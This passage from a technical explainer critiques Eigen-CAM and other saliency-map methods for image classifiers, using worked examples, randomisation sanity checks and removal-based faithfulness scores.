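Each column u of U holds one number per position, and each column v of V holds one number per feature map. The sizes σ run from largest to smallest. Muhammad and Yeasin project the table on the first right singular vector, v₁, so the map is L = O · v₁ = σ₁u₁. The spatial pattern u₁ and the mix of feature maps v₁, scaled by σ₁, approximate the full table with the smallest squared error possible for one such pair.

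Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so v₁ can always be chosen to have no negative entries. The map is then a weighted sum of the feature maps' activations at each position. The largest weights go to feature maps that are strongly active and tend to be active in the same places.

Muhammad and Yeasin assume that training preserves the relevant features up to the last convolutional layer and smooths out the irrelevant ones. If so, the strongest remaining pattern should be important. But a network that recognises 1,000 classes has to keep features relevant to each of them, and most of those features have little to do with any one class.

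### A dog and a cat

Suppose a layer has four positions and two feature maps. Feature map 1 responds to dogs and feature map 2 to cats. A dog fills the top of the picture, a cat sits at the bottom left, and the bottom right is empty. The rows of O are (5, 0), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0).

The squared activations add up to 25 + 16 = 41 for the dog and 9 for the cat. The two feature maps are never active in the same place, so the first singular vector is (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the dog map because its sum is larger.

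| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM for "dog", weights (1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CAM for "cat", weights (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Eigen-CAM, either class | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigen-CAM, centred | 2.83 | 1.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigen-CAM, centred, opposite sign | 0 | 0 | 2.93 | 1.81 |

A user who wants to know why the network gave "cat" its score gets a map that highlights the dog. The cat score does not depend on feature map 1, so Eigen-CAM violates the dummy property.

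The last two rows of the table come from a difference between the published formula and the software. The decomposition does not determine the sign of v₁, because reversing the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves their product unchanged. In the example, v₁ can be (−1, 0) as well as (1, 0), and (−1, 0) gives the values −5, −4, 0, 0. If the software removes negative values, the heatmap is blank. If it only rescales the values to the range 0 to 1, they become 0, 0.2, 1, 1, and the dog is the darkest part of the map. Muhammad and Yeasin give no rule for choosing the sign.

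The Eigen-CAM formula uses the raw activations, but common software first centres them by subtracting each feature map's average. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, adapts its projection code from pytorch-grad-cam, a library of CAM methods. The code includes a comment that centring seems important because otherwise "the image returned is negative". The code in Datature's *Understanding Your YOLOv8 Model with Eigen CAM*, a guide for users of an object detector, also centres the activations.

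Centring makes the projected values average zero, so the map can no longer be negative everywhere. The map now contains both positive and negative values, but centring does not determine the sign. After the software removes the negative values, one choice of sign highlights the dog and the other highlights the cat and the empty corner. The corner is highlighted because centring changes its row from (0, 0) to (−2.25, −0.75), and the reversed direction turns the −2.25 into a positive contribution.

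### Nothing after the layer matters

An Eigen-CAM map depends only on the picture and on the network up to the chosen layer. If a randomisation test replaces all the later weights with random numbers, the network's labels become meaningless, but the map stays the same. Similarly, if someone kept the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, the map would stay the same even though the network's task had changed.

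The Eigen-CAM map can also change when the network's behaviour stays the same, which violates implementation invariance. Suppose we triple the filter weights that produce feature map 2 and divide by three the weights that the next layer applies to it. The scores for every picture stay the same, and so do the CAM maps, because 9 × 1/3 = 3. But the cat's row in the table is now (0, 9), and 81 is more than 41, so the Eigen-CAM map switches from the dog to the cat.

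Small changes in the activations can have the same effect. If the cat's activation were 6.40, its square would be 40.96 and the map would still show only the dog. At 6.41 the map would show only the cat.

### Wrong labels and adversarial noise

Muhammad and Yeasin argue that methods such as Grad-CAM, which pass information back from the output, implicitly assume that the network is 100% accurate. In one of their examples, VGG-16 labels a picture "dogsled" with probability 0.543 and gives "collie" a probability of 0.133. Eigen-CAM highlights the collie, but the methods they compare it with do not.

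Grad-CAM makes no such assumption. It explains the score of whichever class the user chooses, right or wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Guided Grad-CAM to images that VGG-16 had misclassified, and made one map for the correct class and another for the predicted class. A faithful map for "dogsled" should show whatever raised the dogsled score, and a user interested in the collie can choose that class instead.

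The argument makes more sense if the aim is to find objects, because a wrong label can make a class-specific map highlight the wrong place. Muhammad and Yeasin also point out that the convolutional layers may represent a picture well even when the final layers misclassify it. But a bright patch on the collie doesn't show that this happened, because the map would look the same if the activations there had been evidence for "dogsled".

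Their second argument concerns adversarial noise. They altered two pictures with DeepFool, which finds a very small change that makes a network switch labels. The Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16 changed, while the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still highlighted the objects. They conclude that Eigen-CAM is robust and that the noise mainly affects the final layers.

A map that stays the same when the label changes cannot explain that change. In the dog-and-cat example, raising the cat's activation from 3 to 6 doubles the cat score but does not change the Eigen-CAM map. The conclusion about the final layers is also too strong. Those layers receive only the convolutional activations, so the label can't change unless the activations do. The two examples suggest only that the dominant pattern in the activations barely changed.

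Earlier papers had made similar claims for other methods, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for Grad-CAM with their "airliner" example. In *CNN Fixations*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) proposed a method that traces a label back to individual pixels through the activations that contributed most. They showed the method finding objects under DeepFool noise and reported that the noise affected gradient-based maps. Muhammad and Yeasin then reported that the noise affected CNN Fixations too. Each paper relied on one or two selected pictures and counted a map as successful if it stayed on the object.

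### The localisation results

Muhammad and Yeasin's main quantitative evidence is localisation error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, in percent:

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 53.02 | 47.67 | 46.28 | 55.26 | 55.07 |
| CNN Fixations | 65.70 | 55.22 | 57.53 | 54.31 | 56.72 |
| CAM | 67.19 | 57.20 | 60.09 | 48.34 | 55.37 |
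| Grad-CAM | 71.16 | 56.51 | 74.26 | 64.84 | 75.29 |

Eigen-CAM has the lowest error on four of the five networks. The text reports a 2.7% improvement on DenseNet-121, but CAM's error there is only 0.3 points higher than Eigen-CAM's.

The comparison is unequal. Muhammad and Yeasin scored Eigen-CAM's boxes on the whole validation set, whether or not the network labelled the picture correctly. They acknowledge that the other methods could succeed only on correctly labelled pictures. The figures for those methods match those of Mopuri and colleagues, who counted a success only if the network's label was right and the predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5.

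The 30.4% of pictures that VGG-16 mislabels therefore count as errors for Grad-CAM but not necessarily for Eigen-CAM. On the remaining pictures, Grad-CAM's error is about 37.5%, which is lower than Eigen-CAM's 47.67% across all pictures, although correctly labelled pictures may also be easier to draw boxes on. If Eigen-CAM's boxes were equally good on correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures, requiring the right label would raise its error to about 64%, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM.

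ResNet-101 ends in global average pooling, so CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map at its last layer, yet the table lists their errors as 48.34% and 64.84%. The gaps are also large for GoogLeNet and DenseNet-121, which end in the same way. A likely reason is that Mopuri and colleagues drew each method's boxes with the threshold from its own paper. They may also have taken the activations from different layers. Whatever the cause, the 16.5-point gap on ResNet-101 is larger than Eigen-CAM's lead over its best rival on any network.

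*KPCA-CAM* (Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues, 2024) used the same threshold for every method, 15% of the map's maximum, and got the opposite ranking, with Grad-CAM ahead of Eigen-CAM. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, Eigen-CAM's boxes were correct 28.3% of the time on VGG-16, compared with 47.9% for Grad-CAM's. The figures were 55.1% and 69.5% on ResNet-50, and 39.8% and 61.5% on DenseNet-161. All of these figures appear to cover only pictures that the network labelled correctly.

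Karmani and colleagues observe that Eigen-CAM usually finds the object but highlights too little of it. A lower threshold would enlarge its boxes, and Muhammad and Yeasin used thresholds from 5% to 15%, depending on the network. The two studies may also have used different versions of Eigen-CAM, since Karmani and colleagues cite pytorch-grad-cam, which centres the activations before projecting them. Neither study shows whether the highlighted regions were the ones the network used.

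### Do the maps differ between classes?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether other CAM methods are class-specific. They drew 1,000 validation pictures at random for each network and dataset, and kept those that the network labelled correctly. For each picture, they made one map for the network's top-ranked class and another for its second-ranked class. They then measured what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common.

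A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50% in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes and directions of the differences from 50%. This standard is lenient, because two unrelated maps would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. A value below 0.05 is a pass, and a value near 1 means the overlap was typically above 50%.

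| | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.02 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and that result depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer, where on average fewer than 20 feature maps were active. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before pooling, where nearly all feature maps were active, every method except Score-CAM and CASE failed.

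Eigen-CAM was not tested, but it would fail on every network because its two maps are always the same, which makes the overlap 100% for every picture.

Grad-CAM's failures are harder to interpret. The test shows only that the brightest regions of two classes' maps usually shared more than half their pixels, though Williamson and colleagues describe the maps as nearly identical. On a 7 by 7 grid like ResNet-50's, 5% of the picture is about two and a half squares, so two maps can share a peak and differ elsewhere. The overlap may also be correct, because one of their pictures has "green lizard" and "American chameleon" as its top two classes, and a network could well use the same part of the animal for both. In a network with global average pooling, CAM's values just before the pooling are exact contributions to the score, however much two classes' maps overlap.

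CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, is a variant of Grad-CAM that removes what similar classes have in common. It takes the gradient g of the chosen class's score and the average gradient ḡ for the classes that the network most often confuses with it, and computes

g − (⟨g, ḡ⟩ / ‖ḡ‖²) · ḡ

where ⟨g, ḡ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result has no component in the direction of ḡ. CASE multiplies it by the activations to make the map.

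CASE subtracts the evidence that classes share, so low overlap between its maps for different classes is partly built into the method. Low overlap isn't enough to make a map faithful, since a different random map for each class would also have it. When Williamson and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels, ResNet-50's confidence fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that was not statistically significant.

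### Repairs

One way to make Eigen-CAM class-specific is to multiply the activations by the class's gradients before the decomposition. Hugging Face's *eigen_grad_cam.py* does this and otherwise uses the same projection. In the dog-and-cat example, the gradients for "cat" set the dog's column to zero, so without centring, only the value at the cat's position remains.

However, this variant, called EigenGradCAM, projects the contributions at each position onto the first singular vector instead of adding them up as HiResCAM does. Suppose one feature map adds 3 to the score at some position, another subtracts 3 there, and all other contributions are zero. HiResCAM shows the net contribution, which is zero. The first singular vector is proportional to (1, −1), so without centring, EigenGradCAM gives the position a value of about 4.2, or −4.2 if the vector has the opposite sign.

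*Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) adapts Eigen-CAM to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. It multiplies the activations by the absolute values of the gradients, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it. It also reverses the map's sign if the most negative value is larger in magnitude than the most positive one. In one example, the uncorrected map was strongly negative on a person and weakly positive on the background, and reversing the sign moved the highlight to the person.

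The rule always works for uncentred activations that are never negative, because the map then has only one sign. It can fail when the activations are centred. In the dog-and-cat example, it would give the version of the map that highlights the cat and the empty corner, because 2.93 is larger than 2.83.

Chung and Ying tested Seg-Eigen-CAM on 4,411 photographs and three networks. They kept only the highlighted part of each picture, ran the network again and scored how closely the new segmentation matched the original. An earlier gradient-based method, Seg-XRes-CAM, usually preserved the segmentation best. Seg-Eigen-CAM did better when they divided the score by the share of the picture kept, which rewards small highlights.

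KPCA-CAM, the method that Karmani and colleagues introduced, keeps the map independent of the class and changes the way it summarises the activations. They argue that a network's features have nonlinear relationships that ordinary principal components miss. Their method builds a table K of the similarity between every pair of positions and projects it on its first eigenvector. If the similarity is the ordinary product of two rows, xᵢ · xⱼ, the result is the Eigen-CAM map up to a constant. Karmani and colleagues instead use one of two nonlinear formulas:

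K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = tanh(γ xᵢ · xⱼ + r)

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−γ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²)

The tanh version's boxes were correct 72.5% of the time on VGG-16, compared with 28.3% for Eigen-CAM's. The dog-and-cat example suggests why. With their γ of 0.1 and r = 0, the rescaled map is 1, 0.97, 0, 0, whereas Eigen-CAM gives 1, 0.8, 0, 0. The tanh function flattens large values, so more of a strongly activated object stays above the threshold, but the cat's value is still 0.

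When Karmani and colleagues blurred the most highlighted quarter of each picture, the method with the much better boxes did not get a better result. On VGG-16, the network's confidence fell by 55.1 points with KPCA-CAM, 54.8 with Eigen-CAM and 55.4 with Grad-CAM. A map that ignores the class is at little disadvantage in this test, because most ImageNet pictures contain one main object.

### What the map can still show

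Eigen-CAM shows only where a layer's dominant pattern of activity lies in a picture. This can help a developer check whether a layer responds strongly to an object at all. Muhammad and Yeasin also show maps made from the second singular vector, which in the dog-and-cat example would reveal the cat. These maps describe what the layer represents, whether or not later layers use it. But each picture has its own singular vectors, so the highlights in two pictures may come from different mixes of feature maps.

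The PyPI page for pytorch-grad-cam, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, summarizes Eigen-CAM as "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". In *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, Omae and Takahashi (2025) counted 545 citations of the Eigen-CAM paper by July 2025, including papers that used the method in medical imaging and to locate faults in power grids.

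Eigen-CAM is especially convenient for object detectors because it needs only the activations from one forward pass. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with its own label and score, so a Grad-CAM user has to choose one of these outputs and compute its gradients through the detector's final steps. But Eigen-CAM produces only one map per image, even when there are ten detections, so the map cannot explain why the detector reported any particular one.

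In *A Study on the Reliability of Visual XAI Methods for X-Ray Images*, Stodt, Madan and colleagues describe a YOLOv5x detector trained to find 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. On one image with three marked areas of aortic enlargement, the detector found one, missed two, and wrongly reported an enlarged heart. Grad-CAM highlighted the enlargement the detector found, but Eigen-CAM did not. Stodt and colleagues explain that Eigen-CAM shows whatever dominates the activations, which has no direct link to the detection.

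This is a single image, and they judge the maps partly by the correct diagnosis rather than by how the detector reached its own. They praise Grad-CAM for showing little activation at the heart, because the detector's finding there was false. But a faithful explanation should highlight whatever in the image led the detector to report an enlarged heart.

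## Do the maps change when the weights are randomised?

Eigen-CAM's formula shows that its map doesn't depend on any layer after the one it is computed from. Most other methods pass a signal back from the output, and their formulas don't show how much the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured this by replacing learned weights with random numbers and recomputing the maps.

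Everything a network learns in training is in its weights. If a map looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights, it can't show what the trained network learned or where it went wrong.

### Three ways to scramble a network

- **From the output down.** Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and make a map. Then randomise the next layer as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
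- **One layer at a time.** Randomise a single layer and leave the others as they were, to find out which layers the map depends on.
- **Shuffled labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training pictures, train a second network of the same design on them, and compare the two networks' maps. The second network can only memorise. It got over 95% of its training labels right but did no better than guessing on new pictures.

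Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the third test with medical scans. If randomly assigning the diagnoses did not change a map, the map could not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks. It also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). The shuffled-label test used only the small networks.

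They compared maps in four ways. Two use Spearman's rank correlation between the maps' pixel values, one keeping the signs of the attributions and the other taking absolute values first, so that strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and HOG similarity compares the directions of edges. As a reference point, they also compared gradient maps of 50 pictures with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

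### Which maps changed?

| Method | As the layers became random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | The map looked similar, but its signs changed | Mixed |
| Gradient times input | The map looked similar, but its signs changed | Mixed |

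Randomising one layer at a time gave much the same results. Another network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network.

When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into separate patches. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. The integrated gradients maps again changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues remark that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, although the network had learned only random labels.

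Guided Grad-CAM's failure weakens some of the original evidence for Grad-CAM, because Selvaraju and colleagues used the guided version in both of their studies with online workers. The failure is also a little puzzling, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies two maps, one of them the Grad-CAM map, and has to change when that map does. Presumably the fine lines from guided backpropagation dominate both the look of the product and the similarity scores, so a broad shift in brightness has little effect on either.

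### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so it can't explain any network's decision. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which barely changed in the tests.

Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to test it. An edge detector outlines a bird's beak and wings without using the network, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on those features will think the outline confirms this.

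Even an untrained network can produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one filter over a picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For example, a row of pixels might have brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, continuing the same way at both ends. A filter with the arbitrary numbers 2, −3, 2 then outputs 1, 1, 1, 9, −3, 5, 5, 5. The ReLU blocks only the −3, which is right at the edge.

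Each pixel contributes to three neighbouring outputs. Where all three pass through the ReLU, the gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. Near the blocked output, one of these terms drops out. The gradients for the row are therefore 1, 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1, 1, and the edge stands out even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but don't prove it.

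### Why integrated gradients kept the picture

On Inception v3, the shape of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of the network were randomised. The map still resembled the trained network's map by SSIM, HOG similarity and unsigned rank correlation, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The formula explains both results. With a black baseline, an integrated gradients map is the picture multiplied by a grid of average gradients, and randomising the weights scrambles only the gradients. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied pictures directly by random numbers, and found that the picture's structure dominated the product, especially for sparse pictures such as white digits on black.

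No axiom requires the maps for the trained and randomised networks to look different, because completeness, the dummy property and the others constrain the attributions for one network at a time. Integrated gradients satisfies them for both the trained network and the random one, whose output may well depend on pixels all over the picture.

Grad-CAM lacks most of these guarantees, but it passed this test, while the axiomatic method got a mixed result. Grad-CAM did better because it never multiplies anything by the pixel values, and its feature maps and their weights both change when the whole network is randomised. Guided backpropagation did badly on this test and also violates the sensitivity axiom.

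### Signs, black pixels and display

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), made the stronger claim that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They attributed the similarity to the use of absolute values and the many black pixels in MNIST.

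A small example shows how strong these effects can be. Suppose a picture has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two networks produce these maps:

| | Eight black pixels | Ninth pixel | Tenth pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 each | 2 | −1 |
| Second network | 0 each | −1 | 2 |

The maps differ everywhere except at the black pixels, and their signed rank correlation is −1. Taking absolute values raises it to 0.98, because the eight black pixels then tie for the lowest rank in both maps.

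Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives these pixels an attribution of zero, whether or not the network is trained. Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlations for 50 digits. The unsigned correlation over all pixels stayed high as the network became random. When they left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4, and when they kept the signs, it fell to 0.

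They could also explain the 0.4. When they multiplied the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the results had an average unsigned correlation of 0.424, which came from the digit alone.

They also noted that the software hid a change in the attributions by rescaling every map to the same range of brightness. In their examples, the sum of the attributions, which completeness ties to the score, approached zero as the network became random. The same rescaling would hide such a drop in a Grad-CAM heatmap.

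Sundararajan and Taly are right about the numbers, though they tested only one method on one dataset and did not claim to show that integrated gradients is trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which superseded the workshop paper, reports the correlations both with and without signs. The warning about appearance still holds, because people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, as Sundararajan and Taly concede, and many published maps show absolute values.

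### Does the task decide the result?

A map may also stay the same because the correct maps for the trained and randomised networks are similar. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and the randomised network may also respond mostly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore distorts the test. ImageNet pictures may cause the same problem, because they usually show one object near the centre.

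They propose to average over several tasks that the same picture could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability that picture x comes from task t. If the difference is far from zero on any plausible task, the method depends on the network.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the picture from an untrained one:

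- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

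On all three tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. In the espresso example, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient behaved similarly, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer either method. They did not test Grad-CAM.

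Their evidence consists mainly of example maps without similarity scores, but it refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. On ordinary photographs, however, the method's maps did change little when the weights were randomised, so a developer with an ImageNet classifier still can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything.

### What survives randomisation from the top

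Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the randomisation test to rank saliency methods. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which scores poorly on it. When they blurred the highest-ranked patches of a picture and measured the network's response, LRP and guided backpropagation still did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They attribute the disagreement between the two tests to how the randomisation test measures similarity and to what it leaves unchanged in the network.

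SSIM compares windows A and B from the same place in two maps:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The μ's are the average values in the two windows, the σ²'s are their variances, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. If one window contains unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor is about C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). If both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.001, that factor is about 0.01.

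A method that outputs fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient has an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. The SSIM formula may explain this similarity. The study used windows of 5 by 5 pixels, within which an enlarged Grad-CAM map hardly varies. Where both maps are nearly flat, the variances and the covariance are close to zero, so the second factor is close to 1 wherever the highlights are.

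The other objection concerns the network itself. Randomising from the output down leaves the early layers intact until the end, and Binder and colleagues describe three things that can then persist:

- **Blank areas.** If the intact layers do not respond to some part of the picture, nothing built on top of them can respond to it either. A faithful map must leave that part blank before and after. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, the surface of a lake and an area of grass remained unimportant.
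- **Skip connections.** Networks such as ResNet copy a layer's input past the layer and add it back afterwards. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.
- **Strong activations.** Random weights are unlikely to make weakly active units contribute more than strongly active ones.

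A theorem supports the last claim. It assumes that activations in a strong group are at least K times as large as those in a weak group, and that the next layer has random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the groups are the same size and K is 10, the weak group's total contribution has at most about a 3% chance of equalling or exceeding a positive contribution from the strong group. If the weak group has 100 times as many members, this upper bound rises to 25%.

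These arguments also apply to Grad-CAM. In the made-up network with feature maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2), both maps are zero at the top right. Random weights in the final layer can move the highlight between the top left and the bottom row, but never to the top right. We should therefore expect some correlation with the original map even when the classifier is random.

Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should change a faithful map. They recommend a pass-or-fail result that records whether randomisation had any effect, without treating a larger change as better. They also suggest comparing maps only in places where the network can respond, or removing the part of a map that travels through the skip connections before comparing. They admit that both repairs are hard to define in general or depend on the architecture, so the test would be less simple.

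### Results from 2026

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained MobileNetV2 to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves, then randomised its weights from the output down. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many slightly noisy copies of a picture. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's maps before and after randomisation.

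| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| And blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| And blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM responded much more to the classifier, but the gap nearly disappeared once the middle layers were randomised. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test.

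Saini and Manikandan took Grad-CAM's feature maps from just before MobileNetV2's global average pooling. At that layer, Grad-CAM's weights equal the classifier's weights up to a constant factor, so randomising the classifier replaced all of them. The remaining correlation of 0.39 must therefore come from the unchanged feature maps, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument.

The comparison also puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, because Saini and Manikandan took absolute values of its gradients, the step that Sundararajan and Taly criticised. Saini and Manikandan used only 40 pictures, all from four classes of apple leaf. The photographs in this collection have similar layouts and plain backgrounds, so even unrelated networks may produce similar maps.

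Cosine similarity can also be badly misleading, as Angelakis (2026) shows. *qZACH-ViT* introduces a small vision transformer for medical images with a built-in map of the evidence from each patch. After full randomisation, the map's rank correlation with the original was negative, and the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map had clearly failed the test.

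Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and lists of positive numbers that vary little point in nearly the same direction. For example, (1.2, 1, 1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1, 1, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although the highest and lowest values have changed places. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity in this test, at 0.628. Angelakis used only four pictures from each of seven datasets, but this weakness of cosine similarity doesn't depend on the sample.

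*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG similarity rather than SSIM, and finds that some maps keep their structure in a fully random network. For one version of LRP on VGG-16, the rank correlation was still 0.34 and the HOG similarity was 0.46.

The paper also compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats the backward pass as a set of paths through the network, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the path distributions of the trained and the randomised network. This distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised. Pictures whose maps stayed similar did not tend to have similar paths. Much of the effect of the weights is thus lost when a method adds up all the paths into one number per pixel, and people who see only the map still can't see it.

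### What a pass is worth

A faithful map has to depend on the weights, because they determine what the network computes, but an uninformative map can depend on them too. Suppose a program uses a network's weights to seed a random number generator and overlays the resulting noise on the picture. This map changes completely whenever any layer or training label changes, so it passes all three tests even though it contains no information about what the network used.

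Grad-CAM's map is far more closely related to the network than that, but it can still highlight the wrong places despite passing the randomisation test. In the blind-zone experiment, it highlighted parts of the picture that could not affect the score.

A failure is more informative than a pass, provided that the trained and random networks should have had different maps. If only training could make the network favour the espresso over the baboon in a picture, a map that looks the same after all the learned weights are randomised can't be evidence of what the network learned.

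## Does removing the highlighted pixels change the prediction?

A randomisation test can show that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it highlights the right part of the picture. Removal tests check this more directly by hiding the pixels that a map ranks highest, running the network again and recording how much the output changes. If the network relied on those pixels, hiding them should lower the probability of the class more than hiding other pixels would.

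When they introduced Grad-CAM++, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also proposed two scores of this kind, because human ratings and hand-drawn boxes do not test faithfulness.

### Four scores and an example

For the **deletion** score, a tester removes pixels in steps, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability p of the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. With n equal steps, it is

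Deletion = (1/n) · (p₀/2 + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2)

A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. For the **insertion** score, the tester starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The formula is the same, but a high area is good.

The other two scores, those of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, multiply the picture by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright. For picture i, let Yᵢ be the probability of the class with the whole picture and Oᵢ the probability with the masked one. Over N pictures,

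Average drop = (100/N) · Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ

**Increase in confidence** is the percentage of pictures for which Oᵢ is higher than Yᵢ. This can happen if the heatmap hides a cat that was lowering the probability of "dog".

Suppose a picture has four squares, and a made-up network gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, plus 0.5 if the head is visible, 0.2 for the body and 0.1 for the tail. The fourth square is grass and has no effect. A map that ranks the squares in that order gets these scores:

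| | Start | 1 square | 2 squares | 3 squares | 4 squares | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The reverse ranking would get 0.70 for deletion and 0.30 for insertion. For the average drop, suppose the heatmap's values are 1 for the head, 0.5 for the body and 0 elsewhere, and dimming a square reduces its effect in proportion. The masked picture then gets 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7, a drop of 22% from 0.9.

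Each square in this network has a separate effect, so the two areas always add up to 1. A map that does better on deletion therefore also does better on insertion. In real networks, the effect of one region can depend on what else is visible, and the two scores can disagree. Suppose the probability is 0.9 if at least one of two dogs is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. A map that ranks one dog first and the other last gets the same insertion score as a map that ranks both dogs first, 0.80, but its deletion score is 0.80 and the other map's is 0.40.

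### Damage or missing evidence?
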